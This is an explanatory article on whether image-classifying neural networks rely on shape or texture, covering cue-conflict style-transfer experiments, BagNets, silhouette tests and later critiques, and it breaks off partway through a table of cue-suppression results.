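# Shape and texture in neural network image representations: what classifiers use and what reconstructions show

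## What shape and texture mean, and three questions about them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for what it shows. Most classifiers of the past decade have been neural networks, and since 2018 researchers have disagreed about whether these networks identify objects by shape (roughly, an object's form) or texture (roughly, the look of its surface). In the standard illustration, from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues took a photograph of a tabby cat and replaced the fur with the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant, keeping the cat's form. People call the altered picture a cat. ResNet-50, a widely used network, labelled it Indian elephant at 63.9%, indri (a lemur) at 26.4% and black swan at 9.6%, which leaves about 0.1% for the other 997 labels, including every kind of cat. The same network's top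 label for the original photograph was tabby cat, at 71.1%.

Many researchers had expected networks to rely on shape, as people do from an early age. In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed young children a wooden toy and told them it was a "dax". As Scientific American describes the experiment, a researcher then brought out seven more toys and asked which of them were daxes. Some had the shape of the dax but were larger, smaller or made of cloth or sponge, while others had its size and texture but a different shape. The children mostly gave the name to toys of the same shape, even when texture or size differed, according to a figure in a Macmillan textbook. Psychologists call this tendency the shape bias, and researchers later borrowed the term for networks.

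There was also a picture of how networks work that made shape the natural guess. Early layers respond to edges, later layers combine edges into parts such as wheels and car windows, and the last layers combine parts into a car. Geirhos and colleagues call this the shape hypothesis and find it in well-known 2015 reviews by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. It had some evidence behind it. Visualisations of late layers often highlighted object parts, and one 2017 experiment found that networks, like children, gave shape more weight than colour. (Colour is not texture, though, so that result left the elephant-skinned cat an open question.)

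### Shape, texture and a shelf of bottles

An object's silhouette is its outer contour in two dimensions. Geirhos and colleagues use "shape" more broadly, for all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the silhouette, such as the line of a cat's foreleg against its chest. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Baker, Cutler and colleagues add that shading and attached shadows convey shape.

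A further division, between global and local shape, matters more for the arguments about networks. Global shape is the overall form of an object, given by its outline and the arrangement of its parts. Local shape consists of the edges, corners and small parts within a limited patch of the image. In a picture of a cat, for example, the pointed tip of an ear is local shape, while the arrangement of two ears on top of a round head at one end of a long body is global shape. Global shape alone does not always identify an object. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an iPod and a comic book, which have much the same rectangular outline but differ in what is inside it.

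Texture is a pattern whose local statistics are the same everywhere in a region. The technical word for this is "stationary". In a close-up of elephant skin, the wrinkles have roughly the same size, direction and shade of grey in any small window. A cat's face is not stationary, because a small window could contain an eye, the nose or a whisker depending on where it is placed.

This works well for animals but badly for bottles, because a single bottle has no surface that marks it as a bottle. Geirhos and colleagues wanted a texture for each of 16 categories, including bottle, clock and chair. For such categories they chose photographs of many objects of the same kind, such as bottles side by side. These photographs are textures by the definition just given, since a large enough window shows the same necks and labels wherever it is placed. Geirhos and colleagues describe this as "things" becoming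 "stuff", a phrase they take from earlier work on texture. In lecture notes from the Institut Denis Poisson, this kind of texture is called a macro-texture, meaning one made of small but discernible objects.

But every bottle on the shelf still has the shape of a bottle, so a network that labels the photograph "bottle" could have used either texture or small-scale shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that texture cues of this kind contain contours and parts of silhouettes, which they count as local shape. Kim and colleagues instead define texture as a pattern that stays recognisable when the image is cut into small patches of different sizes, as honeycomb does, and shape as geometric structure that does not repeat. The shelf seems a doubtful example of texture by that definition, because a patch smaller than one bottle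 contains a piece of glass and no repetition.

Kriegeskorte described the difficulty in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*: "You can think of texture as shape at a fine scale." This is literally true of some stimuli. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) used Navon figures, which psychologists devised in the 1970s. In such a figure, a large letter H, for example, is made of many small copies of the letter S. The H serves as the shape and the S as the texture, and the two differ only in size.

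The line between shape and texture is a matter of convention, so no experiment on a network can settle where it should go. Some of the disagreement over whether networks use "texture" or "local shape" is therefore about what the words mean. But not all of it is, because both sides would agree that the outline of the cat isn't texture and that the wrinkles of the elephant aren't the shape of the cat.

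### From picture to label

A network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. In a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, the basic operation is convolution. A small filter slides over the grid, and at each position the network multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch under the filter resembles the pattern in the weights, for instance a vertical edge. The sums for all positions form a feature map, which records how strongly the filter responded at each position. Because the network applies the same filter at every position, moving an object in the photograph to the left moves the responses to the left and changes little else. The next layer's filters then slide over the previous layer's feature maps.

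Pooling between some of these layers replaces each small block of a feature map, typically two by two, with a single number, such as the largest of the four values. This halves the map's width and height and discards the exact position of the response within each block.

The receptive field of a unit (one entry in a feature map) is the area of the input image that can affect it. With three-by-three filters, a unit in the first layer has a receptive field of 3 × 3 pixels, and one in the second layer has 5 × 5. A two-by-two pooling step then increases the receptive field to 6 × 6. One more convolution increases it to 10 × 10, because neighbouring entries in the pooled map are two input pixels apart. After enough layers, a unit can draw on most of the image, so it could respond to the outline of a whole cat. Experiments are needed to find out whether any unit does.

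The last layer turns all this into a score for each label. Training adjusts the filter weights over many passes through a set of labelled photographs, until the right labels tend to score highest. The usual set is ImageNet, a large public collection, and the standard classifiers choose among 1,000 of its labels. Training doesn't specify whether to use shape or texture, so a classifier can use any cue that helps it get the labels right.

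The vision transformer, a newer design, cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its main operation, self-attention, updates each list by mixing in information from all the other patches, in proportions that the network computes from their content. Opposite corners of the image can therefore affect each other from the first layer on, whereas a convolutional network needs several layers to connect them.

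An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called the code, and a decoder turns a code into a picture. An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce the input picture. The layers of a classifier before its final scores are also an encoder, and a researcher can train a decoder on their activations after the classifier is trained. The picture the decoder produces is called a reconstruction.

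### Style transfer and the Gram matrix

To make the elephant-skinned cat, Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, a method that grew out of work on texture. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted to produce new samples of a given texture, which called for a description of the texture that leaves out where things are. They took VGG-19, a convolutional network with ImageNet training, and recorded how often its filters responded together. Let $F_{ik}$ be the response of filter $i$ at position $k$ in some layer, and let the layer have $M$ positions. The Gram matrix of the layer has the entries

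$$G_{ij} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} F_{ik}\,F_{jk}$$

Gatys and colleagues write the plain sum and divide by $M$ later, which changes only the scale. The entry $G_{ij}$ is large when filters $i$ and $j$ tend to respond strongly at the same places. These entries are usually called feature correlations, although strictly a correlation would first subtract the averages.

Suppose a layer has four positions and two filters, one that responds to wrinkles and one that responds to grey. If the wrinkle responses are 1, 1, 0, 0 and the grey responses are 1, 0, 1, 0, their products are 1, 0, 0, 0, which average ¼. Shuffling the positions while keeping each wrinkle response with its grey partner reorders the products but leaves the average at ¼. Because the sum runs over every position $k$, the matrix is the same for every arrangement of the same local responses. Here it shows that wrinkles and grey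 occur together at one of the four positions, but not which one.

The arrangement inside each receptive field survives, because the responses $F_{ik}$ depend on it. Shuffling positions in a deep layer is like cutting a photograph into pieces and mixing them, which leaves each piece intact. Gatys and colleagues showed this by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the Gram matrices matched those of an ordinary ImageNet photograph. The result had recognisable local fragments in no global order, and matching deeper layers produced larger fragments.

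The description retains some information about position. In one of their examples, a yellow box near the bottom left corner of the source appeared near the same corner of the copy, and they traced this to filters that respond only along the image border. The description also depends less than they first thought on what VGG-19 had learned about objects. They had found that synthesis failed when the VGG network had random weights, but *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) reports good textures from a single layer of untrained filters. The averaging therefore seems to account for much of the result.

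Style transfer adds a second condition. In the version of Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, the procedure again starts from noise and changes the pixels step by step to make one quantity small:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{content}} + \beta\, L_{\text{style}}$$

The content term compares each response to the new image with the response to a photograph at the same position, in one fairly deep layer. The style term compares the Gram matrices of the new image with those of a second picture, in five layers. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between content and style. The photograph disappears if style is weighted too heavily, and the style barely appears if it is weighted too lightly. Using a photograph of a cat as content and elephant skin as style produces a cue-conflict image, which combines the shape of one class with the texture of another.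 Gatys and colleagues warned that content and style cannot be completely separated, and that usually no image matches both exactly.

### What "using shape" can mean

Asking whether a network uses shape may mean asking about its decisions, the information inside it, or the pictures a decoder makes from that information, and the answers can differ.

A network's decisions can be described by its preference and its reliance. Preference is which cue decides the answer when two cues conflict, and it is measured with cue-conflict images. The usual summary number is shape bias, the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. If a network gives the shape label for 20 images out of 100, the texture label for 60 and some other label for the remaining 20, its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%, because the other labels are not counted. Reliance is how much accuracy falls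 when a cue is removed or weakened. It is tested by cue suppression, for example by smoothing away the fur in ordinary photographs of cats and counting the new mistakes. Burgert and colleagues stress the distinction because a cue may decide the answer in a cue-conflict image merely by being more conspicuous. In an ordinary photograph the fur and the outline both indicate "cat", so a network with a strong preference for texture might lose little accuracy when the fur is blurred, if the outline is enough by itself.

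Encoding is the presence of information in a representation, whether or not the network uses it to make its decision. Researchers usually test for it with a linear probe. They freeze the network and train a linear classifier on one layer's activations to identify, say, the shape in a cue-conflict image. If the probe succeeds on new images, the layer encodes shape in a form that a linear classifier can read. If it fails, the layer may still encode shape in a form that the probe cannot read. Hermann and colleagues could decode shape this way from networks that mostly labeled images by texture.

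A reconstruction is harder to interpret than a probe because the picture depends on the decoder as well as the code. Gatys and colleagues rebuilt photographs from single layers of VGG-19 by adjusting noise until the layer's responses matched those to the photograph. Reconstructions from early layers were almost perfect, while those from late layers lost the exact pixels but kept the objects and their arrangement. This method uses no trained decoder, so the arrangement must have come from the responses. A decoder trained on thousands of cat images can draw whiskers that the code does not specify, and it can also leave out detail that the code contains.

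The answers to these questions can differ widely for the same network, as an invented example shows. A network classifies photographs of tennis balls and pine cones with 99% accuracy. Given a round ball covered in pine-cone scales, it outputs "pine cone". Smoothing the surfaces in ordinary photographs lowers its accuracy to 60%, while distorting the outlines lowers it by two points. Both its preference and its reliance therefore favour texture. But a linear probe on its last hidden layer distinguishes round objects from conical ones with 96% accuracy and scales from felt with 99% accuracy, so the layer encodes both shape and texture. Someone then trains a decoder to reconstruct images from that layer with a low average pixel error. Because the exact position of each scale is hard to predict, a smooth brown average gives the lowest expected error, and the decoder reconstructs the scaly ball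 as a clean, round, featureless ball. That reconstruction alone would suggest that the network responds to shape and ignores texture, even though it classified the ball as a pine cone.

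## The case that convolutional networks classify by texture

Geirhos and colleagues contrast the shape hypothesis with what they call the texture hypothesis, which holds that convolutional networks rely more on the textures of objects than on their global shapes. The evidence comes from tests of networks from 2012 to 2018, and part of it concerns ImageNet more than any particular network. If a program can label most ImageNet photographs correctly without using the object's global shape, then training on ImageNet does little to push a network towards using it.

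### Local features are enough for ImageNet

Gatys and colleagues reported an early version of this result in 2015, in the paper that proposed the Gram matrix as a description of texture. They took VGG-19 one layer at a time, computed the Gram matrix of every photograph in the ImageNet training set, and trained a linear classifier to predict the label from the matrix alone. Later layers gave better accuracy. With the last pooling layer, top-5 accuracy (the share of new photographs whose correct label was among the classifier's five highest scores) was 87.7%, compared with 88.6% for the complete VGG-19 and 0.5% for random guessing among 1,000 labels. A Gram matrix doesn't record where in the image the responses occur, so discarding their arrangement lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

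However, the last pooling layer is poorly suited to isolating local information. Together, the filters and pooling steps of VGG-19 give each unit in that layer a receptive field 268 pixels wide, and the photographs were 224 pixels wide. A single response could therefore depend on the outline of a whole cat, and averaging over positions would not remove that dependence. The result shows that the late responses are enough to identify an object without any record of where they occurred, but not that each response comes from a small area.

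Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that cannot combine distant parts of an image. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1 × 1 filters replace most of the 3 × 3 filters. A 1 × 1 filter covers a single position, so it does not enlarge the receptive field. The three versions have receptive fields 9, 17 and 33 pixels across. The largest covers about 2% of a 224 × 224-pixel image, and the smallest covers less than 0.2%.

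The name comes from "bag of words", an old method of classifying documents by counting their words and ignoring the order. Before deep learning, vision researchers did the same with local image features and reached up to 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. A BagNet first turns each patch into a list of 2,048 numbers. A linear classifier then converts the list into one score per label, which is the patch's evidence for that label. Finally, the network averages the evidence over all the (overlapping) patches:

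$$\ell_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} w_c \cdot f(x_p)$$

Here $x_p$ is one of the $P$ patches, $f(x_p)$ is the list of numbers computed from that patch, $w_c$ contains the classifier's weights for label $c$, and $\ell_c$ is the total evidence for that label. The classifier outputs the label with the highest total.

Suppose an image had only four patches, showing an ear, an eye and two bits of carpet. If their evidence for "cat" is 8, 6, 1 and 1, the average is 4. If their evidence for "dog" is 3, 5, 2 and 2, the average is 3, so the model classifies the image as "cat". Swapping the ear with a piece of carpet changes neither average. The ear also contributes the same amount whether or not the picture contains an eye. Brendel and Bethge point out that, for such a model, a picture of five loose wheels would contain more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

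This method works surprisingly well on ImageNet. In the comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, BagNets with patches of 9, 17 and 33 pixels reached 70.0%, 80.3% and 86.4% top-5 accuracy, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 92.9%. Brendel and Bethge's own figures for the two larger sizes are slightly higher, at 80.5% and 87.6%. The 17-pixel version is about as accurate as AlexNet, the eight-layer network that started the deep learning wave in object recognition in 2012.

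The size of each patch's score mattered little. When Brendel and Bethge set every score in the 33-pixel BagNet to zero or one, depending on whether it passed a threshold, top-5 accuracy fell by only three or four points at the best thresholds. The network's decision is thus close to a count of the patches that score above the threshold for each label.

They also looked at which patches gave the most evidence for each class. For the tench, a large fish, these often showed human fingers against a greenish background, because people who catch a tench tend to be photographed holding it up. Book jackets were identified by the text on their covers, which led to confusion with T-shirts and websites. Typewriter keys counted as evidence for handheld computers, and beaks as evidence for flamingos.

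Few of these cues are textures in the sense of a pattern with the same statistics everywhere. A beak or a finger, for example, is a local shape. Brendel and Bethge observed that most of the evidence lay around the shapes of objects, and that eyes and legs were important for animals. The BagNet results therefore show that local cues of all kinds are enough to classify most of ImageNet, but not that texture alone is enough.

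### How closely ordinary networks resemble BagNets

A network that can combine distant parts of an image might do so even if it doesn't need to. Brendel and Bethge therefore compared BagNets with several ordinary networks. They found that BagNets closely matched VGG-16, a slightly shallower relative of VGG-19, but matched deeper networks less closely.

Brendel and Bethge scrambled ImageNet photographs with the texture synthesis method of Gatys and colleagues, which keeps local fragments but loses their global order. The accuracy of VGG-16 fell from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled objects very hard to recognise. The comparison with people is not quite even, because the method preserves the statistics of a network's own responses, but it is a reasonable test of whether VGG-16 needs the global arrangement. They could not repeat the test on ResNets, because this kind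 of texture synthesis fails with them, for reasons that were not fully understood.

Another comparison asked whether distant parts of an image affect each other's contribution. In a BagNet they cannot. If masking one wheel lowers the score for "bike" by 2 and masking the other lowers it by 3, then masking both lowers it by exactly 5, provided the wheels are further apart than the patch size. In general, for separate changes $\delta_i$ to an image $x$,

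$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\big)$$

The two sides of the equation could differ in a network that used the arrangement of the wheels. Brendel and Bethge divided each image into a grid and replaced every second patch in every second row with its average colour, first one at a time and then all together. For VGG-16, the two sides agreed well once the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. The agreement was weaker in deeper and more accurate networks, so those networks combine distant parts to some extent.

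The last comparison tested whether BagNets and ordinary networks rely on the same parts of an image. Masking the 100 squares of 8 × 8 pixels that mattered most to the 17-pixel BagNet, about 13% of the image, lowered the average probability of the leading label to 0.15 for VGG-16, 0.26 for ResNet-50 and 0.37 for the deeper ResNet-152. Masking the squares chosen by four standard methods for finding important pixels lowered it less, even though those methods had access to the tested network and the BagNet did not. The same small patches evidently matter to both kinds of network, though less so as the ordinary networks get deeper.

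Brendel and Bethge concluded that many networks trained on ImageNet follow "at least in part" a similar bag-of-features strategy. The qualification matters for ResNet-50, which later became the usual example of a texture-biased network. It did resemble a BagNet, but clearly less than VGG-16 did.

### Figurines, outlines and scrambled silhouettes

Psychologists often study recognition by changing one property of an object and leaving the rest alone. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) did this with AlexNet and VGG-19 in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. A network might contain shape information that stronger cues normally mask, which they called "the latency problem", so their experiments remove the competing cues in several ways. The table counts the images for which the correct shape label was among a network's top five; a dash marks tests they ran only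 on VGG-19.

| Images | Number | VGG-19 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes filled with another object's texture | 40 | 8 | – |
| Glass figurines | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Outline drawings | 40 | 2 | 1 |
| Black silhouettes | 40 | 20 | 15 |
| Silhouettes with their parts rearranged | 6 | 5 | – |
| Silhouettes with sawtooth edges | 6 | 0 | – |

In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues tested VGG-19 on 40 images that each gave one object the surface of another, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball and a camel with zebra stripes. Half of the shapes were animals and half were artefacts. The network's top answer matched the shape for five images, the texture for four, and neither for the other 31. It classified an aeroplane covered in otter fur as a hatchet, with "nail" and "hook" as its next choices. People in a pilot study named the shapes easily. When the researchers compared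 only the probabilities of the shape and texture labels, the texture label was more probable for 23 images and the shape label for 17.

*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same group, reports that the networks "classified based on texture" in this experiment, which is a stronger claim than the counts support. Its summary also omits a large difference between artefacts and animals. The shape label had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 artefacts but only 3 of the 20 animals.

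Baker and colleagues offer several explanations for the difference. A network may learn to give texture less weight for artefacts because sofas, for example, come in many fabrics, whereas leopards all have much the same fur. An animal's outline also changes with its pose, so outline is less useful for identifying animals. Or the network might use only local shape, such as the claw of a hammer, which distinguishes artefacts better than it distinguishes one four-legged animal from another. Based on the later experiments, they favour this last explanation.

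The second experiment tested the networks on photographs of glass ornaments. Neither network's top answer was correct for any of the 20. VGG-19 labelled a goose "web site", an otter "oxygen mask" and a polar bear "can opener". It came closest with a grand piano, giving the correct label a probability of 20.6%, second to "radio telescope", but it failed on all five other glass pianos tested afterwards. Many of the wrong labels were for glass or metal kitchen objects, so the networks seem to have responded to the material. This is hard to reconcile with a pure shape account, though glass is an unfair test in one respect, because it has a strong texture of its own.

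Neither network's top answer was ever correct for outline drawings either, although these should have been easier if the glass surface had merely interfered with recognizing shape. The correct label ranked, on average, 328th of 1,000 for VGG-19. "Envelope" was its first or second answer for 14 of the 40 drawings, presumably because photographs of envelopes also show thin dark lines on white paper. Baker and colleagues did not conclude that networks ignore shape. A thin line around an empty area is unlike the edge of a real object, and some wrong answers, such as "hook" and "safety pin", suggest that the network was treating the line itself as the object.

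The same VGG-19 did much better on solid black silhouettes, ranking the correct label first for 12 of the 40 and in the top five for another eight. No surface detail distinguishes one black silhouette from another, so the network must have used the contour somehow. But the fill colour also mattered. The number of silhouettes with the correct label in the top five fell from 20 to 9 when they were red and to 7 when they were white on black. For a red cannon, the top five included "fire engine".

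One silhouette was a simplified bear, with straight lines where a real bear has curves. People recognized it easily, but VGG-19's answers included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", all of which have straight edges. From such errors, Baker and colleagues inferred that the network used short stretches of contour rather than the whole contour. They called this the local contour feature hypothesis and tested it with six silhouettes that VGG-19 had labelled correctly: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin.

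They first cut up the silhouettes and rearranged the parts, which destroyed the global shape but kept most of the local edges. VGG-19 still had the correct label in its top five for five of the six objects, and for the sixth, a shirt, its top five included "sweatshirt". Ten students who saw each image for one second recognised 97% of the intact objects but only about a quarter of the rearranged ones (28% by the results for individual objects, although the paper's text gives 23%).

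Baker and colleagues then did the opposite, keeping the global shape but giving the contour small jagged teeth. Another ten students, shown each image for one second, recognised 92% of them. The correct label was never among VGG-19's top five. Its answers included poodles, curly-coated retrievers and Scotch terriers, whose curly coats have similarly ragged edges.

From this they concluded that the networks use local edges and the relations between neighbouring edges, but have no access to how the parts fit together. It is hard to see how a network that depended mainly on global shape could differ so much from people, though the test used only six images. Rearranging the parts did have some effect, as the correct label was on average 2.26 times as probable before the rearrangement as after it. That could mean that VGG-19 made some use of the arrangement, or just that the cuts damaged some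 local edges.

The teeth in the sawtooth test replace the original local edges with new ones that look like fur. A network could therefore contain information about the outline of a camel and still answer "poodle" because the fur-like edges affect its answer more. Baker and colleagues say that networks trained for object recognition "do not appear to represent global shape at all". Tests of a network's answers can't settle this, because it is a claim about what the network encodes.

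### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues ran a much larger comparison with people, using nine experiments, 97 observers and 48,560 trials. The four networks were AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The 16 categories were five animals (such as bears and dogs), five vehicles (such as boats and trucks) and six household objects (such as knives and ovens). They grouped the networks' ImageNet labels into these categories, so "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

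Each trial lasted 2.2 seconds. The observer saw a small square for 300 milliseconds, the image for 200 milliseconds, and visual noise for another 200, then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The noise was meant to interrupt later processing in the brain, in which signals travel back from higher visual areas to lower ones. The tested networks have no such feedback, so this made the comparison fairer. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. They asked observers to click on the category they saw and to guess if unsure, and told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

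Five of the experiments involved no conflict between cues. People and networks recognised nearly all of the objects in 160 colour photographs with white backgrounds, and turning the photographs grey made little difference. The networks did much worse than people when Geirhos and colleagues turned the objects into black silhouettes, and worse still when only the edges remained. People and networks both recognised nearly all of the 48 photographs of textures, such as elephant skin or a shelf of bottles.

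Geirhos and colleagues pointed out that domain shift could also explain the silhouette and edge results, which on their own seem to show that networks need texture and people do not. Domain shift is the problem that networks tend to do badly on any image that differs greatly from those in their training set. ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, so a low score on edge drawings might mean that the network cannot use shape, or only that thin lines on a white page are unfamiliar to it. The same doubt applies to the results Baker and colleagues got with outlines and silhouettes.

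Cue-conflict images are meant to avoid this problem by including a complete surface texture as well as a shape. Geirhos and colleagues made them by style transfer from the 160 object photographs and the 48 textures, after making sure that all four networks classified every source image correctly. If a network could not recognise elephant skin by itself, its failure to answer "elephant" for the cat would not show that it was ignoring texture.

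The image set has five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in total. In 80 of these the two categories are the same, for instance a bicycle with a bicycle texture, so the analysis used only the 1,200 images in which shape and texture conflict. Ten people saw the full set under the neutral instructions, taking about 47 minutes each.

The score is the shape bias, which Geirhos and colleagues report without the underlying counts. These were the results:

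| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

All four networks gave more texture answers than shape answers, and all four answered very differently from people. AlexNet came fairly close to an even split, while VGG-16 gave nearly five times as many texture answers as shape answers. VGG-16 was also the network that most resembled a BagNet, and the two results are probably related.

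Several control experiments supported the result. Ten other people saw the same images with instructions to ignore the texture and report the shape, and their answers hardly changed, so people seem to go by shape by default. Another ten had instructions to do the reverse, and even they still showed a substantial shape bias. On the network side, a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different large collection of photographs, had a similar preference for texture to one trained on ImageNet. So did networks that were much deeper, wider or smaller than the original four. (Training on Stylized-ImageNet did reverse the preference of ResNet-50, so the preference is not built into convolutional networks as such.)

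In one control, Geirhos and colleagues skipped style transfer and cut the texture photographs into the shapes of objects, much as Baker and colleagues had done. People again favoured shape, but the networks preferred texture less strongly. The counts from Baker and colleagues are consistent with this. With five shape answers and four texture answers, VGG-19 would have a shape bias of 5/9, or 56%, although nine answers are far too few to put much weight on. Geirhos and colleagues consider the cut-out images harder to interpret because they separate shape and texture less clearly. That may be so, but the weaker result also means that the size of the effect depends on how the texture is applied.

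They also noted in a footnote that a substantial fraction of the style-transfer images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. The reported percentages include only answers that matched one of the two cues. Critics later objected to both the images and this scoring method.

If the images are sound, however, networks like VGG-16 and ResNet-50 classify by texture when it conflicts with shape, whereas people classify by shape. Neither a failure to recognise the shapes and textures separately nor the wording of the instructions can explain this difference. This would still be a finding about which cue the networks prefer. The scrambled photographs, most of which VGG-16 classified correctly, are more relevant evidence about whether it relies on texture. There is no equivalent measurement here for ResNet-50.

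Researchers also disagree somewhat about what networks use in place of global shape. Geirhos and colleagues say it is texture. Baker and colleagues say it is texture together with local shape, since their rearranged silhouettes had no texture to distinguish a camel from a violin. Brendel and Bethge's patches include both fur-like surfaces and beaks. All of them agree that global shape has little influence on how these networks classify images. The evidence is fairly strong for the VGG networks and weaker for ResNet-50. The more specific claim that texture outweighs shape rests mainly on the 1,200 style-transfer images.

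## The case that the cue-conflict test misleads

The claim that networks like ResNet-50 prefer texture to shape rests mostly on 1,200 style-transfer images and on how Geirhos and colleagues scored the answers. Burgert and colleagues argued at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 that both the images and the scoring are flawed, in a paper whose title contradicts the original's. In March 2026, Kim and colleagues repeated much of the criticism and proposed a replacement test. Most of these criticisms are sound, but the critics' own tests have similar problems, so it remains hard to say what ResNet-50 uses.

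### Problems with the pictures

Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture. When Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of an aeroplane with the texture of clocks, for example, the clock pattern covered the background as well as the aeroplane. Burgert and colleagues argue that this coverage favours the texture answer in any network that adds up local evidence across the image.

Suppose a network divides a picture of the elephant-skinned cat into 100 patches. The cat's outline runs through 25 of them, and each of these adds 8 points for "cat". Each patch with elephant skin in it adds 3 points for "elephant". If the skin fills the whole picture, "elephant" wins by 300 points to 200. If it covers only the 40 patches on the cat's body, "cat" wins by 200 to 120. The points for each outline patch and each skin patch are the same in both pictures, so the answer changes only because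 one picture has more skin.

The control experiment with cut-out textures fits this account. The networks showed a weaker texture bias when the texture stayed inside the object's outline. But a cut-out also has a cleaner outline than a stylised image, so the background may not be the whole explanation.

Style transfer also copies more than texture. Burgert and colleagues show a boat with a chair texture in which the chairs' contours are visible as well as their colours, so a network that answers "chair" may be responding to a chair leg. Kim and colleagues tested for this leakage by comparing how well networks recognised each category in stylised images, silhouettes and edge drawings. If style transfer separated the cues properly, accuracy on the shape cue should correlate with accuracy on both silhouettes and edge drawings, and accuracy on the texture cue should correlate with neither. Instead,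 accuracy on the shape cue correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not silhouettes, and accuracy on the texture cue correlated somewhat with accuracy on the shape pictures. With so few categories this is suggestive at best, but it implies that the "shape" in a cue-conflict image is largely local contour.

People also have trouble recognising the textures. Kim and colleagues showed 22 people three sample photographs per category, then asked them to name both the shape and texture categories of cue-conflict images. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42%. Their agreement with each other, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. The observers in the original study had recognised nearly all of the texture photographs before style transfer, so the transfer probably caused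 most of the difficulty.

This affects how to read the human shape bias of 95.9%, because someone who cannot tell that the cat's skin is an elephant's will not answer "elephant", even if they would have preferred to go by texture. But unreadable textures do not explain the whole figure. If people had no preference and named the cues they could recognise, about 35% of their answers (42/(78 + 42)) would follow texture, compared with the 4% that Geirhos and colleagues found.

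The cue-conflict test may mislead partly because of how its images define texture. Style transfer matches Gram matrices from VGG-19, so its textures are whatever that network's statistics capture. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such statistics group textures the way people do. The researchers took 5,640 photographs that people had sorted into 47 classes, such as "striped", "blotchy" and "woven", and computed Gram matrices from five layers of each of 12 convolutional networks. A clustering algorithm then sorted the photographs into 47 groups by the similarity of their matrices, without access to the human classes.

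The measure of success was mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing a photograph's group reduces the uncertainty about its class. A perfect match would give log₂ 47, or about 5.5 bits. The best result was about 2.7 bits, roughly enough to narrow the 47 classes to seven. Networks that do better on Brain-Score, a set of tests that measure how well a network predicts brain activity and behaviour in object recognition, did not do better here. The correlations were all slightly negative and far from significant, although a sample of 12 networks could reveal only a strong relationship.

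Clustering is a crude way to get information from a Gram matrix, and a trained classifier could probably extract more. Still, the result makes it less surprising that people struggled with the textures in cue-conflict images. A picture can match the statistics a convolutional network computes from elephant skin without looking much like elephant skin to a person. That would push networks towards texture answers and people towards shape answers in the same experiment.

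Burgert and colleagues raise another doubt about the human results. Observers answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which could have nudged them towards the shape when they were unsure. This is plausible, and it might also explain part of the shape bias among observers whom Geirhos and colleagues had told to go by texture. But Burgert and colleagues did not repeat the cue-conflict experiment with written category names, so the size of the effect is unknown.

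### Removing one cue at a time

The more basic objection is that a conflict between cues measures preference rather than reliance, and better pictures would not fix that. Burgert and colleagues therefore measured reliance directly by suppressing cues. They took 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories, and made four altered versions of each photograph.

Two of these used patch shuffling, which cuts the picture into a grid of squares and puts them back in random order. In a 3 × 3 grid, each square is about 75 pixels wide, which is often large enough to hold a whole part, such as a cat's head, so shuffling mainly disrupts global shape. In a 6 × 6 grid, the squares are about 37 pixels wide, so the cuts also run through ears, paws and wheels, which Burgert and colleagues count as suppressing local shape.

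A bilateral filter suppressed texture by replacing each pixel with an average of its neighbours, giving more weight to those of a similar colour. Fur blurs into an even brown, but the border between a brown cat and a white wall survives because the pixels on either side differ too much in colour to affect each other much. The last version was simply converted to greyscale.

Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of each photograph, either the original or an altered one, so that they couldn't recognise a shuffled cat from having seen it whole. The timing followed Geirhos and colleagues, but the observers chose from an alphabetical grid of written names or clicked "not clear". A network was counted as correct if it gave the right category a total probability above 0.5. The table shows how much of their accuracy on the original photographs people and networks kept on the altered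 ones.

| Observer | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
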